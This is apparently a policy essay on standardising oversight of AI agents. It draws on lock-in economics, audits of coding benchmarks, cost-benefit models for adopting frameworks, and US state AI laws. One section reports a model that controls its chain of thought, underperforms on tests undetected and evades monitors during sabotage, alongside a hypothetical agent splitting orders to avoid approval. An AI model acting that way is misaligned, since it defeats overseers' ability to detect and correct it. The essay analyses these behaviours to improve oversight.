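*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) used the typewriter keyboard to explain lock-in, in which a worse practice persists because changing it costs more than any one user would gain. The layout's inventor arrived at it by trial and error, partly to stop his machine's metal bars from jamming. Other mechanisms had solved that problem by the 1890s, yet the industry settled on QWERTY during that decade.

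David blames three conditions for QWERTY's persistence. First, a machine's value depended on whether typists knew its layout. Second, each typist who learned QWERTY made QWERTY machines more attractive to employers, which gave the next typist a reason to learn it. Third, typists couldn't easily unlearn a layout, whereas manufacturers could cheaply change one, so the manufacturers adapted.

Chance can decide which system wins. David draws on work by the economist W. Brian Arthur, which can be illustrated with an urn containing one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red next rises from one half to two thirds, and after two reds it is three quarters. In this simple version, the share of red balls eventually settles, but it could settle at any level. Arthur and his colleagues proved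 that if being ahead brings a large enough extra advantage, one colour almost certainly takes over the urn. Nobody can predict at the start which colour that will be, and the early draws matter most.

Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, asked whether an industry could stay trapped in a worse standard when a better one was available. They found that it couldn't if the firms had the same preferences and complete information. But if firms are unsure about one another, they may all keep the worse standard, which Farrell and Saloner call "excess inertia".

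Suppose the restaurant and its main supplier both let the ordering agent use a shared password, which is worth 5 points to each. A proper agent identity would be worth 8 to each if both adopted it, but only 2 to a business that switched alone. If the restaurant thinks the supplier will also switch with probability *p*, switching is worth 2 + 6*p* on average, which is more than 5 only if *p* is more than one half. If each business thinks the other is 40% likely to switch, both keep the password, although both would gain if they switched together.

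A standard can help here even if it contains no new ideas, because publishing it makes each firm more confident that the other will move. Committee meetings help too, since they let firms tell one another what they plan to do.

*Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) showed that when an industry switches gradually, the first users to move bear more than their share of the temporary costs of being incompatible. It also described "excess momentum", the opposite of inertia, in which an industry switches too readily and strands everyone who still uses the old system. A standards body that tries to cure inertia could cause excess momentum.

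The historical evidence for lock-in is weaker than the theory. David cites wartime US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on a rival layout paid for itself within ten days. But Klein (2007), in *Paul David on Path Dependence*, notes that critics have seriously contested the facts of David's examples, including the keyboard and the victory of VHS over Betamax. David says his story doesn't establish how much of the world works this way. Lock-in is therefore a good reason to check whether a decision would be hard to reverse, but it doesn't show that waiting is safer, since in David's account competition between firms, without any committee, drove the typewriter industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system".

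### Do oversight practices lock in?

The keyboard story applies best to agent identity, because the restaurant's agent can order only from suppliers that recognise its proof of identity. A common format for incident reports also becomes more useful as more companies adopt it, but a company can handle its own incidents without one.

Compatibility matters much less for human approval, drills for stopping an agent, or rules about who reads the logs, because the restaurant can change any of these without telling its suppliers.

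These practices can still become hard to change for other reasons. Staff learn a procedure, auditors build checklists around it, and software companies design screens for it. Under EU law, a provider that follows a cited harmonised standard also gains a presumption of conformity, while one that adopts a better method outside the standard has to show by other means that it complies. A provider may therefore keep the worse method even if other companies' choices don't affect it. This makes a premature harmonised standard riskier than a premature voluntary guide with the same content.

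However, someone is in charge of a standard. A committee can revise the text, and the European Commission can restrict or withdraw its citation. Nobody could order a change in typewriters, because nobody controlled the machines, the typists and the typing schools together. Lock-in to a standard should therefore be easier to undo, as long as somebody notices the problem and has a reason to act.

### How quickly does a text go out of date?

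A slow procedure can leave much of a standard out of date by the time it is published. Suppose 30% of the provisions still valid at the start of each year go out of date during that year. If *t* years pass between finalising the text and publishing it, the share still valid on publication is 0.7 to the power *t*. Half the provisions would be out of date after slightly less than two years.

The duty to keep logs is much more stable, because investigators will need a record of what an agent did whatever kind of model runs it. If only 5% of such provisions go out of date each year, the share still valid after *t* years is 0.95 to the power *t*.

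| Time since the text was fixed | 30% out of date each year | 5% out of date each year |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 91% | 99% |
| One year | 70% | 95% |
| Three years | 34% | 86% |
| Five years | 17% | 77% |

Both rates are assumptions, and no one seems to have measured the real ones. But the delays are realistic. The EU's EN 18286, for example, took almost a year to get from public enquiry to legal effect. A year's delay would do little harm to a quality management standard, because the methods are old, but it could do much more to a standard that names particular tests for AI models.

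Most standards contain both stable duties and fast-changing methods. If half of a standard's provisions go out of date at 5% a year and the other half at 30%, about 60% of the whole is still valid after three years, but a reader won't know which 60%. This is a good reason to put duties and methods in separate documents, or at least to separate them clearly within one.

Even a subject as stable as logging has details that may change. A rule to keep a record that the agent can't alter should last for decades, but a required file format or list of events to record might need to change as soon as agents gain a new ability.

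The formula also makes decline look smoother than it usually is. One change in how developers build models could invalidate every provision that relied on the old design in the same month. A committee might see nothing wrong for two years and then find that a whole chapter no longer works.

### A coding test that lasted eighteen months

SWE-bench Verified was a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems for comparing AI models. Each problem came from a real bug in an open-source program. The model received a description of the bug and the program's code, and had to write a fix that passed tests it couldn't see. The original SWE-bench appeared in 2023. OpenAI then had three software engineers review each of 1,699 of its problems, and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

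Developers were soon routinely reporting their scores when they released a model. OpenAI also tracks coding ability as part of its Preparedness Framework, so a faulty measurement could affect safety decisions.

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In one case, the hidden tests accepted only repairs that created a function with a particular name, which was not in the problem description.

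That percentage is about 82 of the 500 problems. If no model could solve those without inside knowledge, even a perfect programmer would score only about 84%. The best model had reached 80.9%, so the benchmark could measure little further improvement.

The problems and their solutions were public, and developers train models on public code, so some models had already learned some of them. With some prompting, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each reproduce details of a problem or its official fix. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible.

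Bad tests make a model look less capable than it is, which could leave a safety threshold untriggered, while leaked answers make it look more capable. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, and a single score isn't enough to tell which is larger. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

A standards committee couldn't have kept up with this. If it had decided in August 2024 to require SWE-bench Verified and had needed no time for drafting, ISO and the IEC's normal 38 weeks of votes and comments would have left the standard useful for about nine months before OpenAI abandoned the benchmark. A project that took the full 36 months to reach its approval stage would have got there eighteen months after OpenAI's decision.

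The replacement, SWE-bench Pro, lasted an even shorter time. OpenAI recommended it in February, mainly because it seemed to suffer less from leaked answers. Models' scores on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then carried out a fuller audit and estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken. Some tests were too strict, and others let incomplete repairs pass. In July, less than five months after recommending the benchmark, OpenAI retracted the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. By then, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had adapted its testing software to the benchmark and was publishing models' results, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

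OpenAI deserves credit for publishing both audits, but it seems to have named a successor too quickly. It did not check the second benchmark as thoroughly as the first until after recommending it.

### When a model's written reasoning becomes a worse guide

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act, in text developers call the chain of thought. A person or another model can read it for signs of trouble. If the restaurant's agent wrote that it would split a large order in two to avoid the approval threshold, a monitor could stop the agent before it placed either order.

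Researchers had warned that chain-of-thought monitoring might not last. In mid-2025, several people at OpenAI, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-signed a paper that called the method valuable but "fragile", Gizmodo reports. Later evidence was more encouraging. By April 2026, OpenAI had published tests in which reasoning models had difficulty controlling what they wrote in their chains of thought, which would make it hard for them to hide a plan. In August, OpenAI was expanding its use of this kind of monitoring.

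On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to the company's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can control its chain of thought better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection, and it sometimes evaded the monitors while carrying out sabotage. The technical document published with the model, as quoted by The Stack, describes "significantly lower full-context monitorability".

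Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to hide, which makes them less alarming. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages inside ordinary text. It also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. That last result is harder to interpret than it would have been a year earlier, because a model that is better at hiding might also attract fewer flags.

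The method has become weaker but hasn't failed, which makes it harder for a standard to handle than the benchmark. If a standard had required developers to monitor their models' reasoning, a developer could have followed it in the same way before and after September while the protection declined. Nothing would have prompted the committee to revise the text unless developers had to test their monitors on each new model and report the results.

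The US agencies' guidance on agent incidents came out six weeks after OpenAI's report. It still includes agents' reasoning among the things to monitor, but doesn't depend entirely on this weakened method. OpenAI has similarly concluded that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

The technology could also change in ways that make monitoring harder. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times and so can do more of their work without writing anything down. The experts Fortune interviewed didn't necessarily think this had made Astra itself harder to monitor, but were more worried that OpenAI had made the technique respectable and that other companies would take it further until no one could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting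 organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

This is a strong argument for acting early. A standard written now could influence which designs become normal, whereas one written after every developer has adopted unreadable designs would require them to rebuild their products. The main difficulty is that there is no settled way yet to measure monitorability, so a fixed minimum score could stop being useful, as SWE-bench Verified did. It would be safer to start by having developers run a shared set of tests on each new model and publish the results. That wouldn't stop a company from choosing an unreadable design, but it would make the choice visible before others copied it.

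### What waiting costs

Delay does the most harm where systems have to work together. Farrell and Klemperer's *Coordination and Lock-In* finds that competition between incompatible networks is unstable at first, and chance events can affect who leads. Later the market tips to a monopoly and becomes hard for new firms to enter. Leading firms often profit from incompatibility, so the paper favours public policy that encourages compatible systems. This suggests agreeing on a common method of identifying AI agents while several are still competing, even if the first version is imperfect.

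Without a common method, the first large vendor may set the rules. Suppose a large software company gave away its agent identity service until most suppliers used it. Farrell and Saloner's 1986 paper shows that a temporary price cut can keep a competitor out permanently. The service might be good, but the vendor would decide who could connect to it and when to change it. OpenAI has already done something milder with coding tests. It chose a benchmark, dropped it, recommended another and dropped that one too. It moved much faster than a committee could have, but its rivals had no vote, and it was deciding how to measure its own products.

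Delay also leaves auditors with little to check against. Without an agreed requirement, an auditor can ask whether the restaurant follows its own approval policy but has no firm basis for calling the policy too weak. Customers comparing agents from different makers have the same problem.

Waiting doesn't always produce the missing knowledge. If every company records near misses and refused approvals in its own way, nobody can combine the figures, and in three years a standards committee may know little more than it does now. The committee can therefore standardise what companies record before it standardises what they do. A recording standard would do little harm if it turned out to be wrong, and the records would help the committee write the next standard.

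### Principles first, detailed rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes starting with principles, which makes it possible to act early without fixing the details. A speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a principle. Drivers and police can easily tell whether someone has broken the speed limit, but the limit may be wrong for an icy road. The principle still works on ice, though people will argue about what speed is reasonable.

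Schuett and colleagues recommend that policymakers begin with principles for developers of frontier models, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent outsiders should closely check how developers interpret these principles, and governments should urgently hire people who can do this. Rules can then become more detailed as good practice emerges. A requirement should be specific only if people understand the risk well and know what behaviour would reduce it. Some requirements, such as the categories of information that developers must report, could already be specific. Schuett and colleagues apply this advice to voluntary standards as well as to law.

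The benchmark case supports them. A duty to measure coding ability with a test whose validity the developer has recently checked would have survived both of OpenAI's retractions, while a rule that named either benchmark would not have. Naming a test also encourages developers to train for it. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen's emissions scandal as an example of a company gaming detailed rules.

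The second case supports them less clearly. A duty to detect misbehaviour reliably would still apply after September 2026, and OpenAI would have to show that its monitoring worked on Astra. But the public knows about the decline because OpenAI measured and reported it. A less candid developer could keep its old monitors and claim to satisfy the principle. Enforcing a principle requires an inspector who can tell when a developer's way of meeting it is no longer good enough, and Schuett and colleagues concede that regulators have limited expertise and information.

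Their proposal is based on the belief that regulators can judge a company's safety measures more easily than they can design them. This is plausible, since people can often judge work they couldn't do themselves. It is less plausible when the judgement depends on months of testing inside the company.

The proposal also assumes that developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires, because a handful of rich companies build frontier models. But the restaurant has no lawyer to work out what "appropriate oversight" of an ordering agent means. The proposal covers only frontier developers, and small organisations that use agents but don't build them probably need specific instructions sooner, even if some of these go out of date.

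Nuclear regulation in the United States moved in the opposite direction, from detailed rules towards principles. The shift began in the 1990s, after the rules had proved burdensome and had failed to prevent the accident at Three Mile Island. Schuett and colleagues point out that the US military had developed the technology, so regulators initially knew more than the industry did, which isn't true of AI. The nuclear case is therefore a poor argument for starting with detailed rules for AI, and it also shows that expert regulators can get the details wrong.

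Schuett and colleagues are probably too cautious about logs. They group the review and retention of logs with filters that block harmful requests, and want standards for the whole group to stay quite abstract because the best techniques will change. But the reasons for keeping logs change more slowly than filters do, so a committee could separate the two and set a minimum retention period now.

### Expiry dates, reviews and withdrawal

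A standards body can also write detailed provisions and plan to replace them, as ISO and the IEC already do with their technical specifications and publicly available specifications. Calling a document provisional is useful, but a publicly available specification can last up to six years, which is far too long for the fastest-moving subjects. OpenAI, for example, adopted and rejected two coding benchmarks in less than two years.

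Versioned frameworks, such as Anthropic's policy and TeleTrusT's guide to IT security, can keep up better. But a text that can be repaired quickly can also be weakened quickly, as Anthropic's policy was when the company dropped its pledge to pause. Publishing the reason for each change and keeping old versions available makes weakening easier to spot, though it doesn't prevent it. Contracts and laws also need to state which version applies. Naming one edition keeps its mistakes in force, but a restaurant whose contract names whichever edition is current accepts future changes it hasn't seen.

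Fixed review intervals work best when they match how quickly each provision goes out of date. Suppose a committee wants at least 70% of its provisions to still be valid at each review. It has to review them every year at the 30% rate, but can wait almost seven years at the 5% rate. The five-year limit that ISO and the IEC set for reviewing a first edition would suit a duty to keep logs, but by then only about a sixth of the faster-changing provisions would still be valid.

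An expiry date is stricter than a review because the provision lapses unless the committee renews it. A bad provision therefore can't survive through inertia. But committees miss deadlines, and an important safeguard could lapse as a result. Expiry suits named tests and techniques better than basic duties. If a named test expires, the general duty to test the model should remain.

| Provision for overseeing agents | How fast it may go out of date | Main cost of waiting | A reasonable approach now |
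|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a log the agent can't alter | Slowly | No evidence after an incident | A full standard with a review every five years |
| How an agent proves its identity to other companies | Moderately fast | Incompatible systems or control by one vendor | An early common specification with numbered versions |
| A person approves high-risk actions | Slowly for the duty, fast for the method | Weak approval that nobody can audit | A general duty, with each organisation testing its own triggers |
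| A named test of a model's abilities | Very fast | Scores that no one can compare | A separate list whose entries expire after six months |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | Fast, and possibly all at once | Designs that make it impossible | Shared tests on every new model, with published results |

No review schedule would have caught every problem in the two cases. A review of SWE-bench Verified in August 2025 might have found nothing alarming, and one in August 2026 would have come six months too late. Committees therefore also need events that trigger an early review. One sensible trigger is when scores stop rising near the top of a benchmark. OpenAI cited slowing progress as a reason it had looked more closely at the tests. A new model design is another trigger. Anyone who finds a serious fault, including researchers outside the committee, should also be able to ask for a review.

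Withdrawing a provision is harder when people depend on it. A company that has paid for an audit against a test will be unhappy to learn that the test is worthless, and the committee will feel pressure to offer a substitute at once. OpenAI's experience with SWE-bench Pro is a good argument for resisting that pressure. When OpenAI retracted this second recommendation, it asked the research community to build better benchmarks instead of naming a third. A standards body could do the same, as long as it states clearly what companies must still do in the meantime.

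## Should an organisation adopt a framework early or wait?

A standards body can postpone a decision until it knows more, but an organisation that already runs AI agents has some approach to overseeing them in the meantime, even if that approach is to do no checks at all. It can adopt one of today's voluntary frameworks, knowing that the text may change, or keep its own arrangements until a stable standard appears.

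### What each choice costs

Early adoption takes staff time. Someone has to list the company's agents, decide what each may do, write procedures and train people to follow them. If the framework changes, they have to redo some of this work. Frameworks can change quickly: Singapore's IMDA published version 1.5 of its framework for agents less than four months after version 1.0. Controls also slow everyday work, as Singapore's GovTech learned when its developers had to approve their coding agents' requests.

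Waiting leaves an organisation's agents without the framework's controls for longer and makes those controls harder to add. Suppose a restaurant chain lets its ordering agent log in to 40 suppliers' websites with the managers' passwords. Setting up separate accounts at the start might take an hour per supplier. A year later, the stock software may depend on the same passwords, so the chain would have to change both systems without interrupting its kitchens' food orders. It may also have lost a catering contract to a competitor that could show the customer an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

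An organisation that waits may also lose its say in what the standard contains. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised financial institutions to respond to NIST's early work on agents, because they could help shape standards before these affected procurement and supervision. Pillsbury has an interest in this advice, since it offers to help clients write such responses. A company can also comment on a draft without adopting anything, and a single comment probably has little effect among the hundreds NIST receives. Experience makes a comment more useful, though, because a company that has tried short-lived credentials, for example, can tell NIST where they fail.

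### What hospitals gained by going first

Earlier management methods provide some evidence on timing. *Customization Or Conformity?*, by Westphal, Gulati and Shortell, used a survey and archival data to study how more than 2,700 US hospitals adopted total quality management, a set of methods for continually improving an organisation's work. It examined how each hospital put the methods into practice and what the hospital gained in efficiency and legitimacy, meaning acceptance by others as a properly run hospital.

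Early adopters tailored the methods to their own needs and became more efficient. Later adopters tended to take on the version that had become normal by then, and they gained legitimacy rather than efficiency. DiMaggio and Powell would have expected this pattern.

*The Sequence of Isomorphism* (Seyfried, Döring and Ansmann, 2021) found a similar pattern in people's reasons for adopting when it compared two surveys on quality management, one in higher education and one in healthcare. Early adopters more often had instrumental reasons, such as solving a problem, while late adopters were more likely to be responding to others' expectations. People may remember their reasons as more sensible than they were, but Staw and Epstein (2000) also describe earlier quantitative research in which technical criteria predicted early adoption and became weaker predictors over time.

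The division between practical early adopters and conformist late ones is probably too simple. In *Institutionalization, Framing, and Diffusion*, Kennedy and Fiss (2009) also studied US hospitals. They argue that economic and social considerations interact, and that both early and late adopters respond to how they frame the decision.

The hospital results also don't show that adopting early caused the gains. The hospitals with the most to gain from better methods may have adopted them first, in which case they would have benefited more whenever they started. A restaurant chain that adopts an AI framework early only because its board likes to be modern might not benefit in the same way. A late adopter can still choose the parts that suit its own work instead of copying the usual version, though it may need to explain its choices to auditors who expect that version.

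### Companies that adopted ISO 9001

ISO 9001 is the international standard for quality management systems. Companies can be certified to it, as they can to ISO/IEC 42001. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) analysed a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. They used what they knew about each company to estimate how likely it was to adopt ISO 9001, and compared adopters with similar companies that had not adopted it.

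The adopters were far less likely to go out of business afterwards. Among the survivors, adopters' sales, employment, payroll and average earnings grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but total injury costs did not.

This is better evidence than a case study because it includes companies that didn't adopt and companies that failed. But matching can only account for what the researchers measured. Only about 0.6% of companies adopted in a given year, so the adopters may have been unusual in other ways. An ambitious and competent manager might both apply for the certificate and keep the company in business, and databases don't record competence. Some companies may also have sought certification because a large customer had promised them a contract if they got it. Their sales would then have grown even if the standard had no effect on how they worked, though the contract would still have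 been a benefit of getting certified.

Levine and Toffel compared adopters with non-adopters, so their results are better evidence for adopting a management standard at some point than for adopting it early.

### How far the older results apply to AI

ISO/IEC 42001 is the closest AI equivalent to ISO 9001, so it could have similar effects on paperwork and customers. A supplier choosing between two unfamiliar software companies may well prefer the one with a certificate.

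The results are less useful for judging how much work an organisation would have to redo if it adopted an AI framework early. ISO has always left at least six years between editions of ISO 9001, so a company that adopted one could expect to use it for a long time. Frameworks for AI agents change much faster. The hospitals were also adapting methods that manufacturers had used for years, but there is no long record of overseeing AI agents to draw on.

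The main benefits were also commercial, namely efficiency, legitimacy and sales growth. A company considering an AI framework wants to know whether it will prevent an agent from emptying the payroll account, and neither those benefits nor IMDA's case studies of agents can settle that.

### A worked choice

An organisation can still make a rough estimate from its own figures. Suppose adopting a full framework would cost the restaurant chain €300,000, and if it adopts now, there is a 40% chance that the framework will change enough to require €200,000 of rework. The expected cost of adopting now is €300,000 plus 40% of €200,000, or €380,000.

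If the chain waits a year, it still pays the €300,000, plus €60,000 to retrofit agents already in use. Suppose the chance of a €2 million incident during that year is 6% without the framework and 3% with it. The extra 3% risk adds €60,000 in expected losses, which brings the expected cost of waiting to €420,000.

Adopting now is therefore €40,000 cheaper on average. The two options cost the same when the chance of rework is 60%, because €300,000 plus 60% of €200,000 is also €420,000. If the chain thinks a major change is more likely than that, it should wait.

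All these figures are invented, and the one for incident prevention is the hardest to estimate. If the framework prevented no incidents, waiting would cost only €360,000 and would be the better choice. Adopting now is better only if the framework prevents at least a sixth of incidents. A vendor's promise is poor evidence for that figure. The chain could estimate it better by reviewing its own near misses and judging which ones the framework would have stopped.

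The estimate also leaves out the time spent on controls. If managers across the chain spent a combined 20 hours a week approving orders, at €40 an hour, their time would cost about €42,000 over the year, slightly more than the advantage of adopting now. A spending limit built into the software costs almost nothing to run, so the choice of controls can matter as much as when the organisation adopts the framework.

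The calculation omits other factors, some favouring waiting and some favouring early adoption. At 5% interest, postponing €300,000 for a year saves €15,000, which lowers the break-even chance of rework to 52.5%. But the stable standard may take longer than a year to arrive, as it has for companies waiting for the EU's human oversight standard. If the wait lasts two years at the same risk, it costs at least €480,000, and adopting now is cheaper unless the chance of rework is above 90%. A lost contract would also add to the cost of waiting.

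Averages can also mislead a small company. A large chain could survive a €2 million loss, but the same loss might close a business with four restaurants. The smaller business would have good reason to pay more than the average loss of €60,000 to avoid a 3% chance of losing €2 million.

### Adopting only what the frameworks share

The chain can also adopt only the elements that most current frameworks for agents share, such as limited access, logs and a way to stop the agent. A later standard is unlikely to drop these.

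Suppose these common elements account for €150,000 of the €300,000. A 10% chance of €50,000 in rework adds €5,000 to their expected cost. The chain adopts the rest a year later for €150,000, plus €20,000 in retrofitting. If the common elements prevent two thirds of the incidents that the full framework would, the remaining expected loss is €20,000.

| Expected cost | Adopt everything now | Wait a year | Common elements now, the rest in a year |
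|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting the framework | €300,000 | €300,000 | €300,000 |
| Rework | €80,000 | none | €5,000 |
| Retrofitting | none | €60,000 | €20,000 |
| Extra loss from incidents | none | €60,000 | €20,000 |
| Total | €380,000 | €420,000 | €345,000 |

This option is best because it separates the stable parts of the framework from the parts that may change. Adopting everything now exposes the whole project to rework, while waiting leaves the agents without safeguards that are unlikely to go out of date. Adopting everything now would be cheapest only if its chance of rework fell below 22.5%.

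The chain should still consider whether it would want each element even if no framework existed. It would clearly want limited access, but it probably wouldn't want a rule that a manager must approve every order.

The common elements also have to be useful on their own. If half of them are useful only with monitoring software that the chain has postponed, the chain will have spent €150,000 mostly on paperwork.

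### Colorado repeals a law that companies had prepared for

Colorado's recent repeal and replacement of its 2024 AI Act shows how companies that prepare early for a law may have to redo work. The Act was the first comprehensive state AI law in the US. It required companies using "high-risk" AI systems, such as software used in hiring decisions, to take reasonable care, which they could demonstrate with a risk management programme consistent with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

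The Colorado AI Act never took effect. In June 2025, DLA Piper (2025) gave the law's start date as 1 February 2026, but the state later moved it to 30 June. In mid-March 2026, a working group set up by the governor proposed a replacement. On 24 April, Cooley's *State AI Laws* (2026) advised companies to keep preparing for the existing law because the changes might not pass. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the governor signed the repeal on 14 May.

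Cooley's advice was reasonable at the time, since an unprepared company would have been in trouble if the amendments had failed. But it shows how hard it is to estimate the chance of rework, even for specialists who follow the subject closely.

Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) describes what companies can keep from their preparations for the original law. The replacement law drops the annual impact assessment, the risk management programme and the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general, so work on these no longer serves its legal purpose. Testing, documentation, review processes and an inventory of AI systems may still be useful.

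From 1 January 2027, a company that uses an automated tool in an important decision about someone must tell them beforehand. If the decision goes against them, the company must explain the tool's role within 30 days and, on request, offer a review by a trained person who can overrule the decision, where this is commercially reasonable. It must also keep records for three years. A company that already knew which tools it used, and had trained people to question them, has much more to reuse for these duties than one that had mostly filled in impact assessments.

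Even the new duties aren't final. The attorney general proposed detailed rules in August and issued interim rules in October, which would require a company to complete each review within 45 days. The AI company xAI is also challenging the law in court. The parties have agreed that the attorney general can't begin enforcing it until two weeks after the court rules on a motion that xAI had not yet filed by late October. The start date for companies hasn't moved, so they have to prepare for rules that may change again.

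### Is it a defence that everyone else was waiting?

A company might postpone a safeguard because its competitors have done without it, but this has been a weak argument in US courts since the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932. The T.J. Hooper was a tugboat caught in a storm without a working radio receiver, so its crew missed the weather reports. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that tugs commonly went without receivers at the time. The court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost.

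The same reasoning could apply to the ordering agent. Suppose the agent orders €90,000 of beef that the supplier can't resell, and the chain could have prevented the order by spending an afternoon setting an order limit. A court might find the chain negligent even if no other restaurant had set one. The chain would have a better excuse for omitting a safeguard that cost €5 million.

Early adopters can't rely on custom either. If a popular framework leaves out a cheap and obvious safeguard, a company that followed it fully could still be held liable, as the tugboat's owner was. German law similarly distinguishes generally accepted rules from the state of the art.

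Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards already have legal force in the US. Courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, and a framework such as NIST's can help them determine that. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Incentives or Obligations?* similarly describes compliance with voluntary standards as "effectively becoming a baseline for reasonable conduct", even in states without AI laws.

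This is plausible, but "legal force" is too strong. The argument comes from general negligence law, under which a standard can be evidence of reasonable care but isn't conclusive. Many AI frameworks are also too general to decide a case. If a framework tells companies to set "appropriate" limits, a judge still has to decide whether €500 or €50,000 was appropriate for a restaurant.

Adopting a framework can make a company's position worse if the company doesn't follow it. If the chain's written policy requires a manager to check every order above €500, and the records show that nobody did, the supplier's lawyer has useful evidence. A small company may therefore be better off with a short policy it follows than with a long one copied from a framework.

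Adopting a framework may bring financial benefits outside court. Kierans and colleagues cite research on nuclear security, conducted with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that thoroughly documenting governance can reduce an operator's liability and improve its access to insurance and finance. But insurers have studied nuclear plants for decades, and they may find it harder to tell a good AI governance policy from one that only looks good.

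### State laws that reward following a framework

Some US states have tried to make the legal benefit more certain by naming frameworks in their laws. A company relying on such a law should read its exact wording.

Texas has had a legal defence tied to framework compliance in force since 1 January 2026. Morgan Lewis' *Texas Joins the Emerging Landscape of State Level AI Governance* (2025) lists substantial compliance with NIST's framework as a defence in its own right. The wording in the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025) appears narrower. A defendant escapes liability if it discovers a violation in one of several ways. One is through "an internal review process", which counts only if the defendant substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's profile for generative AI or with another recognised framework. On this reading, a company that follows the framework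 but learns of the violation from a newspaper has no defence under that clause. The clause is awkwardly worded, so a court might read it differently.

The framework adds less protection than it seems to, because a company that finds a violation through its own testing or user feedback has a defence without any framework. The attorney general must also give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. Since the clause refers to the most recent version of NIST's profile, a company that relies on the clause may have to update its controls whenever NIST revises the profile.

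The defence covers only cases that the attorney general brings under this law. The law mostly prohibits intentional wrongs, such as building a system to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage suicide. The defence would not help the restaurant chain if the beef supplier sued for negligence.

Colorado's old law also offered a defence to companies that followed a recognised framework, such as NIST's or ISO/IEC 42001, and found and fixed their violations. The repeal removed this defence, and complying with the new law is no defence under other laws. In *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, Shook, Hardy & Bacon considers the loss less significant than it appears. That seems right for the old duties, since a company doesn't need a defence against a duty that no longer exists.

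California considered and rejected a much stronger defence. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the original bill would have protected a developer from claims for injury or property damage if a private body had certified its AI model, except where the harm was intentional. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of those bodies. The committee warned that immunity discourages people from taking care, and the state's Chamber of Commerce and a consumer lawyers' group opposed the bill.

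The governor signed a different version on 9 September 2026. Under the final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. This is a sensible compromise, because a careful company can present its audit and an injured person can still show that the auditor missed something. But the state has until the start of 2028 to set the criteria for auditors, so the provision may be of little use until then. National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) notes that California has also barred defendants since January from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

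Montana imposes a duty instead of offering a defence. Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) requires an organisation that lets a critical AI system control critical infrastructure to write a reasonable risk management policy that takes into account NIST's framework, an ISO standard or a similar text. The ISO standard appears in the code as "ISO/IEC 4200", apparently a misprint for 42001. A plan prepared under federal requirements also satisfies the duty.

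| State | Status | What a company gains by following a framework |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | In force since 1 January 2026 | A defence against the attorney general, apparently only if its own review found the violation |
| Colorado | Old law repealed on 14 May 2026, new duties from 1 January 2027 | No defence under the new law |
| California (SB 813) | In effect from 1 January 2027, with criteria for auditors due by 2028 | An audit that a court can consider as evidence |
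| Montana | In force | Helps it meet a duty, but provides no defence |

Developers of frontier models have another reason to watch federal standards. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois let these developers meet some state duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by September 2026, so developers can't yet plan around one. The presumption of conformity can give European companies a firmer benefit.

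These laws should make little difference to the decision for most organisations. The largest Texas penalty for a single violation that can't be fixed is $200,000. If the restaurant chain operated in Texas and thought it had a 1% chance of such a penalty each year, a perfect defence would be worth $2,000 a year, far less than the cost of adopting a framework.

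## Does having a standard make oversight better?

In the restaurant chain's calculation, adopting a framework early paid off only if it prevented at least a sixth of incidents. Nobody seems to have measured that share for any AI standard. A standard can reduce harm only if organisations adopt it, their staff follow it, and the practice it describes works. Even then, harm may not fall, because people may take more risks once they feel protected.

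Suppose that, under a standard, restaurant managers must approve every large order that an AI agent places. If 60% of restaurants adopt the standard, managers in 70% of those restaurants read the orders, and they catch half of the harmful ones, the standard stops 21% of harmful orders (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5). But if all restaurants feel reassured by the standard and let their agents place 30% more large orders, about 3% more harmful orders get through than before. These figures are invented, but there is evidence of problems at each step.

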